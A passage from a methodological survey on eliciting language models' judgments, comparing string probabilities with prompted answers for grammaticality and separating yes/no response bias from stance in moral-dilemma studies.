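$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Here $P_u(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the words in the string, and $|s|$ is the string's length. The subtraction and the division keep a sentence's score from dropping just because it uses rare words or is long, respectively. Hu and colleagues point out that the result averages how much more probable each word is in its context than in general.

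In the invented example, suppose the logarithms of the word frequencies add up to −25 for "The moon emerge" and −29 for "The moons emerge", because "moons" is a rarer word. The SLOR scores are then (−23 + 25) / 3 = 0.67 and (−24 + 29) / 3 = 1.67, so the grammatical string scores higher.

Pauls and Klein introduced SLOR in 2012 for another purpose, and Lau, Clark and Lappin applied it to acceptability in 2017. They created flawed sentences by machine-translating good ones into another language and back, then asked people to rate them. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) recalls that their best model's scores correlated at 0.53 with the ratings, and that the probabilities correlated reasonably well only after correction. By 2020, newer models had reached 0.70 to 0.74. Clumsy translations can be odd in meaning as well as in grammar, so these figures show how well the scores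 predict overall acceptability rather than grammaticality alone.

The best formula in the 2020 study was not SLOR but one called PenLP, which ignores word frequency and corrects less for length:

$$\text{PenLP}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left((5 + |s|)/6\right)^{0.8}}$$

Going from 10 words to 20 doubles the divisor in SLOR but raises the one in PenLP by only about half.

Tjuatja and colleagues found direct evidence that SLOR corrects too much. They replaced its fixed corrections with two adjustable numbers, $\beta$ for word frequency and $\gamma$ for length:

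$$\frac{\log P(s) - \beta \log P_u(s) + \gamma}{|s|}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0 gives SLOR. They instead fitted both values to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from the 2013 *Linguistic Inquiry* sample, using Pythia and OPT models. The best $\beta$ was below 1 for every model, so SLOR had overcorrected for word frequency, and the best $\gamma$ was above 0, so it had overcorrected for length too. The new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by as much as 0.17 over SLOR. That closed 46% of the gap to 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the participants.

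Larger models needed less correction for word frequency, apparently because they are better at predicting a rare word when the context makes it likely. Ranking models by SLOR may therefore underrate the larger ones. But a researcher has to fit the adjustable formula to human ratings. Tjuatja and colleagues tested each fit on held-out sentences, which guards against overfitting. Still, a score tuned to predict ratings measures acceptability, and it will reproduce any illusion that the raters shared.

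None of these formulas removes the effect of a sentence's message on its probability. SLOR can correct for "moons" being a rare word, but not for a strange combination of common words, as in "The moon ate the morning". This is probably a large part of why the AUC stayed at or below 0.75 with SLOR too.

### Whether a comparison should be necessary

Evelina Leivada and colleagues reject the use of minimal pairs for this purpose. According to Hu and colleagues, Leivada's group argues that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a better version beside it, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. The group also argues that if probability revealed grammaticality, all grammatical sentences would fall above some cutoff and all ungrammatical ones below it, but no such cutoff exists.

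It is unreasonable to expect a cutoff in raw probability to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probability approaches zero as they grow, so infinitely many of them are less probable than "The moon emerge". This would be true even of a model with flawless grammar, so the lack of a cutoff can't count against a model. Correcting for length avoids this problem, but probability would still depend on the message a sentence conveys, which would blur the boundary.

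Hu and colleagues also defend using different tests for people and models. They argue that a test should suit its subject, just as one wouldn't judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is reasonable up to a point. It is also easy to overstate how well people judge single sentences, since their ratings in Juzek and Häussler's study often fell on the other side of the midpoint from the linguists' verdicts.

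But part of the objection still holds, because a sentence's probability alone doesn't show whether the model treats the sentence as grammatical, whereas a speaker can at least give an opinion. The researcher also has to supply the other sentence in the pair, which requires knowing in advance what might be wrong with the first. String probabilities are therefore better for testing a rule someone has already thought of than for finding a new one.

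Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, also argue that reading off probabilities isn't a language task, because it yields numbers that people must interpret. They prefer to ask the model whether a sentence is correct, as one would ask a person. Their objection is less convincing, because people must also interpret a rating of 5 out of 7. Prompted judgments also have problems of their own.

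### Likelihood and grammaticality

In *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition*, Roni Katzir (2023) argues that people distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical, and that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models. He gave ChatGPT the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. Only "destroys" agrees with "duck", but ChatGPT chose "are".

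Katzir chose "are" and "destroys" because he wanted the ungrammatical word to be the likelier one. "Are" is among the most common words in English, and a destructive duck is hard to imagine. He expects English speakers to follow the grammar anyway. The two words arguably don't make a minimal pair, but a stronger objection is that he asked ChatGPT a question, so the answer may not reflect the model's underlying probabilities. He also tested a 2023 model, and he accepts that later ones may get such examples right, though he maintains that they would still be judging by likelihood.

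An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang and colleagues compare the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely to appear in people's writing, because writers often make that agreement error and seldom need to describe such a key. A model trained to predict text should therefore learn to give it a higher probability.

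Hu and colleagues' derivation only partly answers Katzir. It shows that likelihood can carry information about grammaticality, and that comparing two versions of the same message reveals it. But the grammar in the derivation is that of the people who wrote the text. A model that only reproduced how often they write each sentence, slips included, would prefer the grammatical sentence in every pair, whether or not it kept a separate record of what is grammatical. Its preference would be stronger for rarer errors, so it should be weaker for a common slip like the one about the key, even though that sentence breaks the rule just as clearly.

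So probabilities from well-made pairs can show that a rule predicts a model's preferences, but not that the model distinguishes breaking the rule from doing something unusual. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal states that separated grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences better than probability did. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found that other properties of the sentences could not fully explain a similar result. If these findings hold up, it is too strong to call the distinction "entirely foreign" to models.

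## Asking a model for its judgment

Most companies that sell access to their models don't share the probabilities those models assign to text. To study such a model, a researcher has to ask it which sentences are acceptable, much as linguists ask speakers.

### Yes/no verdicts and forced choices

A yes/no prompt contains one sentence and a question such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" A forced-choice prompt contains both sentences of a minimal pair and a question about which is better.

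A model can answer wrongly because it misinterprets the question, even if it has learned the rule. A yes/no verdict also needs a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, so two models could rank every sentence identically and still give different verdicts because their thresholds differ. A forced choice needs no threshold, but the model must match each label to the right sentence, and it may favor whichever sentence comes first. Psychologists find the same weaknesses in people, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls them criterion bias and position bias. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, show how to measure a speaker's readiness to say "yes" separately from the ability to tell good sentences from bad.

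### The dispute over 80 sentences

An early dispute about prompting centered on the threshold problem. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight areas of grammar. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

The models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always answering "yes". They said "yes" 74.7% of the time, and the newer GPT-3 version did so 89.1% of the time, so it was right about nearly all the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones. When a question was repeated, the estimated chance that a model's answer would change was between 18% and 26%. Eighty people who took the same test did far better on the ungrammatical sentences and changed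 their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to the grammatical violations.

The changing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models ran on default settings, which at the time picked each word partly at random. A model with a constant 87% probability of saying "yes" would change its answer about 23% of the time without any change in what it had learned. Later models also seem more consistent. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had four Llama and Qwen models rate sentences containing "if" five times each, and found good to excellent consistency.

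Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) published a reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They turned the 80 sentences into minimal pairs and compared string probabilities, which requires no threshold. The two GPT-3 versions scored at or near 100% in every area except nested clauses, where people had also done badly (47.1%). The probabilities also tracked people's disagreements with the answer key. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it. Some of those disagreements were reasonable. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counted as ungrammatical.

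In the original study, people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely. In their reply, Hu and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions as the people, and the lean toward "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 version. Both GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, so the lean can't have been the only reason for their low accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not tested, scored higher than people.

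In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to applying different standards to people and models, which is the complaint about minimal pairs described earlier. This objection matters if the claim is that models judge sentences as people do, but less if the claim is only that they have learned the contrasts. It doesn't apply to GPT-4's high score, because GPT-4 answered the same question as the people. In a follow-up with larger models, Dentella and colleagues reported 80% accuracy for ChatGPT-4 and 76% for people, although they maintain that such models do not comprehend language as people do.

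### What a wrong answer shows

A model's probabilities and its answers can differ even on a question as simple as which word comes next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes two ways to test subject-verb agreement. A researcher can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered perfectly would assign the same probabilities both times.

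The six models tested, which included three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, did not reliably give answers that matched their probabilities. Probabilities measured directly were almost always at least as accurate as prompted answers. The answers followed the probabilities less closely as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Forced choice was more accurate than yes/no verdicts for every model that did better than chance.

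Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule. They suggest treating string probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as performance. Katzir rejects that distinction for language models. He argues that a person who makes an agreement error may correct it given more time, but that extra time doesn't help a model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models can overcome errors when the prompt includes worked examples or when they reason before answering. Worked examples are the weaker evidence, because they might teach the model the rule instead of helping it use one it already had.

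Developmental psychologists call the extra work that a test requires "task demands", and they worry that a young child may fail a test only because the question was confusing. For example, turning sums into stories adds a reading task to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that such demands would hurt small models most. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. As predicted, the advantage of probabilities over forced choice was smaller in larger models. On a word-prediction task, it also shrank during one model's training.

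For grammar, the effect of size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families hardly beat chance at any size when prompted. All 13 models were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The study is therefore better evidence about base models than about chatbots.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) warns against ignoring task demands and against dismissing a model's competence because it reaches the right answer differently from a person.

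Right answers can also mislead, since a model may get them from the prompt. *Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o difficult BLiMP pairs with an explanation of a point of grammar. The model's accuracy averaged 75.8% when the explanation was irrelevant and 90.2% when it described the rule being tested. A researcher looking for implicit rules should therefore keep the rule out of the prompt.

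Asking for step-by-step reasoning can also change the judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". It paraphrased both, decided that both were grammatical, and picked the second because it was "clearer". But the second is ungrammatical, because "ever" needs "only" to be where it is in the first sentence. Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases hid this difference.

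### Accurate methods that disagree

Larger models handle the demands of prompting better, but their answers still may not match the probabilities they assign. The most thorough comparison is *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), which tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP and the two *Linguistic Inquiry* samples. For each pair, it compared string probabilities with the answers to eight prompts, five forced-choice and three yes/no.

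Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Juzek and Häussler used, was only about 0.25. To see what that means, suppose each method picks the right sentence 85% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$$

of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 means that they cover a quarter of the distance from there to 100%, so they would agree on about 81%. Both would be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with 2% if the errors were unrelated. Most of the pairs that one method got wrong, the other would get right. A researcher using the errors to work out a model's rule could therefore reach a different rule with each method.

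Probabilities were more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, and less accurate from 70 billion up. That boundary is approximate because Song and colleagues tested no models between 32 and 70 billion. Their models date from 2024, and newer models can answer such questions well at much smaller sizes.

### A test of introspection

Even a weak match between a model's answers and its probabilities might mean that the answers are based on those probabilities but reflect them inaccurately. The match could also arise because both reflect facts about English that any good model learns. Song and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these explanations. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than those of a nearly identical model.

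They measured how strongly each model preferred sentence $S_1$ to sentence $S_2$ in two ways. The direct preference is the usual difference between their log probabilities. For a forced choice, the prompted preference uses the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". It averages over a prompt $p_1$ that lists $S_1$ first and a prompt $p_2$ that lists it second:

$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \frac{P(1 \mid p_1)}{P(2 \mid p_1)} + \log \frac{P(2 \mid p_2)}{P(1 \mid p_2)}\right]$$

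They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. They used only the 294 pairs on which the models and methods disagreed enough to make the test informative.

The most similar models were versions of OLMo, an open model, trained on the same text in a different order. Among the OLMo models, a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.13 with its own probabilities and 0.14 with those of the others. Across all 21 models, answers predicted the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model's answers had no extra advantage in predicting its own probabilities. A simpler test, in which models chose the better of two next words, gave the same result.

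So a model's answer about a sentence contains information about English, but apparently no special information about that model. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind prompted answers is distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities. They acknowledge that failing to find introspection doesn't prove its absence. The OLMo comparison, the strictest, used only base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a size at which prompting works less well. An analysis of the largest models found no advantage either, but it couldn't compare near-identical models as the OLMo comparison did.

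### Sentence stress

Most of the contrasts in these studies come from standard grammar tests. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used a less common contrast, in which stress changes what a sentence means. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

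Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, each with a context that made one version better, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models trained to follow instructions, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He compared the probabilities the models assigned to the strings with their answers to two forced-choice prompts and two yes/no prompts.

Probabilities beat chance for every model and beat prompting for the small ones, but the best result came from forced choice. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reached 95.3% with one forced-choice prompt and 91.7% with the other, both well above its score from probabilities. Forced choice also clearly beat probabilities for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion in the earlier study.

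Yes/no prompts generally did worse than forced choice, and a lean toward "yes" can't explain the difference. Pasternak counted an item as correct if the model favored "yes" over "no" more strongly for the good sentence than for the bad one. A model could therefore say "yes" to both sentences and still pass, and a lean that was equal for both would cancel out.

He argues that models rarely add emphasis unless asked, which distorts the probabilities of sentences that contain it. Forced choice succeeds, in his view, because the prompt already includes the emphasis, so the model doesn't have to produce it. This explanation also has to assume that the rarity of emphasis affects some positions in the sentence more than others. Otherwise its effect should cancel out, since both sentences in a pair contain emphasis.

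To test whether unfamiliar output was the problem, Pasternak replaced the familiar markers with ten invented ones, each a random string of punctuation before the stressed word and its mirror image after it. For example, "swam" might become "@;#swam#;@". If it was, the invented markers should hurt probabilities more than forced choice, and they did. Forced choice significantly beat probabilities in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five. Probabilities still beat chance for every model, which suggests that the models had learned something about stress that doesn't depend on particular symbols.

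### Production and comprehension

Pasternak proposes that string probabilities test something like production, while prompts test something like comprehension. If so, the two methods can give different results without either being wrong, just as a person can understand a dialect without speaking it.

His results only partly support this. Both kinds of prompt present the sentence as something to read, so both should benefit if comprehension is what matters. But performance on yes/no prompts fell to about chance with the invented markers. Forced choice may do better mainly because it puts the two sentences side by side, which makes it obvious what the question is about. Pasternak recognizes this possibility, but notes that his yes/no prompts may simply have been poor.

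Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, looked for a distinction between producing and comprehending text in a model's word probabilities. They had a Llama model write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then measured how the probabilities of the same words changed under other prompts. Asking the model to rate a poem instead of writing one changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write. Switching to rating also had the larger effect in four other models. But a request to rate a poem implies that someone else wrote it, and other people's poems may differ from the model's, so ordinary text prediction could produce the shift without a separate ability to comprehend.

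After "John infuriated Bill", people are more likely to take "he" to mean John than to mention John next when given no pronoun. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found this difference between interpretation and production in three of four models, but only with certain prompts.

Another reason not to take the terms "production" and "comprehension" literally is that the model processes the sentence as input under both methods. The methods differ in whether the researcher records the model's word-by-word predictions along the way or its answer to a question at the end. The terms are useful names for what the two methods measure, but the evidence does not show that a model has separate systems for production and comprehension.

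### Choosing a method

For a small model or a base model, string probabilities on minimal pairs are the better choice, because a wrong answer to a prompt may only mean that the model can't handle the question. For a large open model, both methods are worth using. If they disagree, the probabilities are better evidence of what the model tends to write, and the prompted answers are better evidence of how it will judge text it is given, such as essays it has to grade. Forced choice is also worth trying when the sentences contain symbols or formatting that the model would rarely produce, though so far the evidence for this comes only from sentence stress.

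With a closed commercial model, prompting is usually the only option. If the aim is to find out whether the model distinguishes two inputs, forced choice in both orders is the best starting point, but other methods sometimes work better. In Lam and colleagues' study of pronouns, a yes/no question gave the most human-like results for three of the four models, and forced choice gave them for the fourth. A researcher should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model lacks a rule.

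Yes/no questions make sense when the real task involves one input at a time, such as deciding whether to accept a request. The researcher can still build matched inputs, ask about each in a separate conversation, and compare the rates of "yes" answers. The difference between the rates shows the effect of the feature being tested, even if the model answers "yes" too often.

Ratings can measure how large a difference is, but a single rating is imprecise. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) collected ratings from twelve models for general statements like "birds fly". Ratings averaged over the models clearly showed the human pattern, but one part of it was rarely significant in individual models. Averaging over models would hide any rule specific to one of them, so a researcher studying a particular model should average over repetitions and wordings instead.

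## Separating the judgment from the form of the answer

A model's answer to a yes/no question depends partly on the question's content and partly on response bias, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of content. In the grammar tests described earlier, GPT-3 leaned toward "yes". On moral questions, chatbots have more often leaned toward "no". A researcher who overlooks this bias can mistake it for a moral principle.

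### Advice that changes with the question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how people and four models answered the same dilemmas: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers worded the question about a dilemma in two opposite ways. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on it. Answering "no" to both means deciding both to stay on the call and to leave it.

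Models often did this. For dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, 404 Media reports an average yes–no difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. If every question had asked whether to act, a bias toward answering "no" would have looked the same as a preference for inaction. A researcher could then have concluded that the models followed the rule that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. By reversing the questions, Cheung and colleagues were able to show that the models had both biases.

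The lean toward "no" probably comes from chatbot training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither.

Other answer formats cause problems too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgments. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared binary answers with answers on a continuous scale and found a consistent negative bias. One of their tasks was judging the sentiment of a text, so the problem isn't confined to moral dilemmas.

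### Three explanations for one "no"

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of signing the order? Answer yes or no." It may be biased toward the word "no", toward the last option, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Changing "approve" to "oppose" doesn't separate these biases, because "no" is still the same word, still comes last and still rejects what the question proposes. If the model answers "no" to both versions, the researcher can detect a bias but can't tell which of the three it is, even by repeating the questions many times.

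The next experiment should depend on the source of the bias. Alternating the order of the options controls for a bias toward the last one, and changing the labels controls for a bias toward a particular word. Neither change would control for a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates these explanations with a battery of question forms. It starts from the reversed question. Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favor an action when the question is whether the model approves of it, so that favoring it means "yes". Let $p_-$ be the share that favor the action when the question is whether the model opposes it, so that favoring it means "no". The stance $z$ and the bias $b$ are then

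$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Both can range from −1 to 1. A positive stance favors the action, and a positive bias is a pull toward "yes".

Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 30% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, which is slightly in favor, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is a strong tendency to answer "yes". A researcher who asked only about approval would report 90% support for the action, and one who asked only about opposition would report 70% opposition.

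### Separating the word from its position

The next step is to ask both questions again with "Answer no or yes". Suppose the invented model now gives these results:

| Order of options | Favors the action, asked about approval | Favors the action, asked about opposition | Stance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No, yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A pull toward the word "yes" has the same effect in both orders. A pull toward the first option favors "yes" in one order and "no" in the other. So the average of the two biases gives the part due to the word, and half their difference gives the part due to position:

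$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{0.6 + 0.2}{2} = 0.4 \qquad\qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{2} = 0.2$$

The two parts add up to 0.6, the bias in the usual order.

The word part still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a tendency to accept whatever the question proposes. Huang separates them with neutral labels. In one version, the model is told to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another version swaps the letters. Crossing the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves the verdict effect.

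The verdict effect is the share of answers that mean "yes" minus the share that mean "no". A model that treated approving and opposing as opposites would score zero, because it would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A score of 0.42 means that 71% of the answers meant "yes".

### Two models with different biases

Huang applied the battery to 20 dilemmas, 19 of them in Cheung and colleagues' wording. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. It included 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. Some configurations refused to answer two dilemmas set in a veterinary practice, so the main results use the other 18.

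| Configuration | Bias with "yes" first | Word part | Position part | Verdict effect with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time (a bias of −0.91). Most of this bias came from the word "no" itself, and the rest came from a tendency to pick the last option. When the model answered with letters instead of words, the bias toward rejecting almost disappeared.

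A respondent who neither approves nor opposes could also honestly say "no" to both questions. But a neutral model should still reject both when it answers with letters, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. It also nearly always picked a course of action when it could answer in its own words.

The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 deserve some caution. Each comparison needs a readable answer to every version of a question, and only 43% of the planned yes/no comparisons and 46% of the planned letter comparisons met this requirement. The letter results come from just 11 dilemmas.

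GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed an ordinary check for bias, because its answers were nearly balanced between "yes" and "no" in both orders. But when the labels were letters, it tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. A neutral model would reject both statements, so neutrality can't explain this. It is also unclear why the tendency vanished with "yes" and "no". A pull toward the word "no" might have hidden it, but Luna leaned toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not".

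The first version of the paper, from July 2026, found no verdict effect in any leading model. The revised version added Luna and other new models, and found the largest effects in some of the newest models.

Even Luna's effect depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang reran the battery with the whole question reworded, as in "leave" and "stay", instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, too small to distinguish from zero. Luna instead favored the word "no", and Sonnet 4.5 still answered "no" to almost everything. So the +0.42 describes how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", not a general tendency to agree.

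Reasoning reduced the largest biases but didn't always remove them. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting reduced the position part of the bias from −0.13 to −0.02 and left the word part about the same. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the model does any. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 didn't reason on 96.5% of calls.

### Bias is largest in close cases

A model that strongly favors an action will say so in any format, while one that is undecided can tip either way. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability:

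$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, $m$ is the strength of the bias, and $s$ is how gradually the answers change with the stance. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. For a dilemma on which the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), the two questions give 0.73 and 0.27, a bias of 0.46. For a dilemma with $\theta = 0.8$, they give 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04.

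A small average bias can therefore mean either that the pull has little effect on the model or that the dilemmas were too easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its yes/no bias was only 0.01. Gemini 3 Flash had a similarly small bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests large pulls toward "no" and toward the first option that partly cancel.

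A strong bias also makes the rates of "yes" for two matched inputs harder to compare. If a model answers "no" 95% of the time, both rates are near zero, and a real difference between the inputs may hardly show.

Reversing the question doesn't fully recover the opinions that such a bias hides. The formulas imply that $|z| + |b|$ can't exceed 1, so with an average bias of −0.91, the measured stances in that order must average less than 0.1 in size, however strong the model's opinions are.

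### Ratings and free answers

Huang also measured each stance without a yes/no answer, by having the models rate how acceptable an action and its alternative were in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. On an axis from −1 to 1, the stance on a typical dilemma varied between versions by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the axis's two units. So the ratings distinguish dilemmas well, though a stance of 0.1 might change sign with another wording.

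In a separate test, the models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified the 23,035 answers. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. In the median configuration, the decisions correlated at 0.87 both with the ratings and with the stances from the balanced yes/no questions. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the correlation with the yes/no stances was lower (0.70), as expected if its bias had hidden some of its stances.

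These correlations show that the methods rank dilemmas similarly. A method that shifted every stance by the same amount would leave the correlations unchanged, so the questions still need balancing. But the correlations are good evidence that the yes/no format caused much of the inconsistency, and that the models' underlying preferences are steadier than their yes/no answers.

Changing the answer format also helps identify real disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash favored sacrificing someone in several dilemmas where the other models did not. In one dilemma, set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while the average of the leading models was −0.67. It gave the same verdict when the rating scale was reversed and when it answered freely, so the format did not cause the difference.

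### What counts as a sample

Repeated answers from one model all come from the same trained system, so they are more like repeated answers from one speaker than answers from many speakers. Even in a study with 1.35 million trials, each answer therefore can't be treated as a separate participant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers may be independent draws from the model's possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

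*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions. For a claim about moral dilemmas in general, the unit is the dilemma. If a study runs $D$ dilemmas $R$ times each, the standard error of the average bias is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{DR}}$$

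where $\sigma_d$ is how much the bias varies between dilemmas and $\sigma_r$ is how much it varies between runs of the same dilemma. Suppose both are 0.4. Running 20 dilemmas once gives a standard error of 0.13. Running them a thousand times lowers it only to 0.09, and so does running 40 dilemmas once. Treating the 20,000 answers as independent would give 0.004, which is far too precise.

Researchers should also sample different wordings of each question. For the median configuration in Huang's ratings, random variation between runs accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between versions of a question. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore add dilemmas and wordings before adding repetitions.

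Huang is right to calculate the margins of error from the 18 dilemmas, but even 18 overstates the number of independent cases. Some dilemmas are versions of the same story, such as one about acting and one about not acting, and there are only 12 different stories. A simulation in the paper also found that its 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 90% of the time. This hardly matters for a bias as large as Sonnet 4.5's, but it does for the many small ones.

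Huang used the original data to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas, before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted averages were close to the actual ones, at −0.44 against −0.49 for the word part and −0.37 against −0.32 for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The average bias seems to carry over to similar dilemmas, at least for this model, but it can't be used to correct a single answer.

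Measured position bias can also change over time. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name had not changed and its reasoning was turned off. Its overall lean toward "no" on the same questions stayed at −0.27. Anyone who combines data from different months should first repeat some of the old questions.

### From a stance to a rule

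All these corrections change the question but not the story. A stable stance shows that a model judges a story in much the same way however the researcher asks, but it doesn't show which feature of the story produced the judgment. For example, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a stance of 0.35 on assisted suicide in the version about acting and 0.50 in the version about not acting. It may follow a rule about actions and omissions, or it may be responding to something else that differs between the two texts. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the features of the story separately and balance the questions for every version.

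## Turning judgments into a rule

After varying the features separately and correcting for response bias, a researcher has a table of inputs and judgments that many different rules could have produced. The rule the researcher finds depends partly on the form they allow it to take. It might be a set of weights, a logical condition such as "refuse if the request mentions a weapon and asks for instructions", or a list of principles in ordinary language.

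### Weights

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two summaries, A and B, that differ in clarity and length. Logistic regression treats each feature as pushing the choice by a fixed amount, adds up the pushes and converts the total into a probability:

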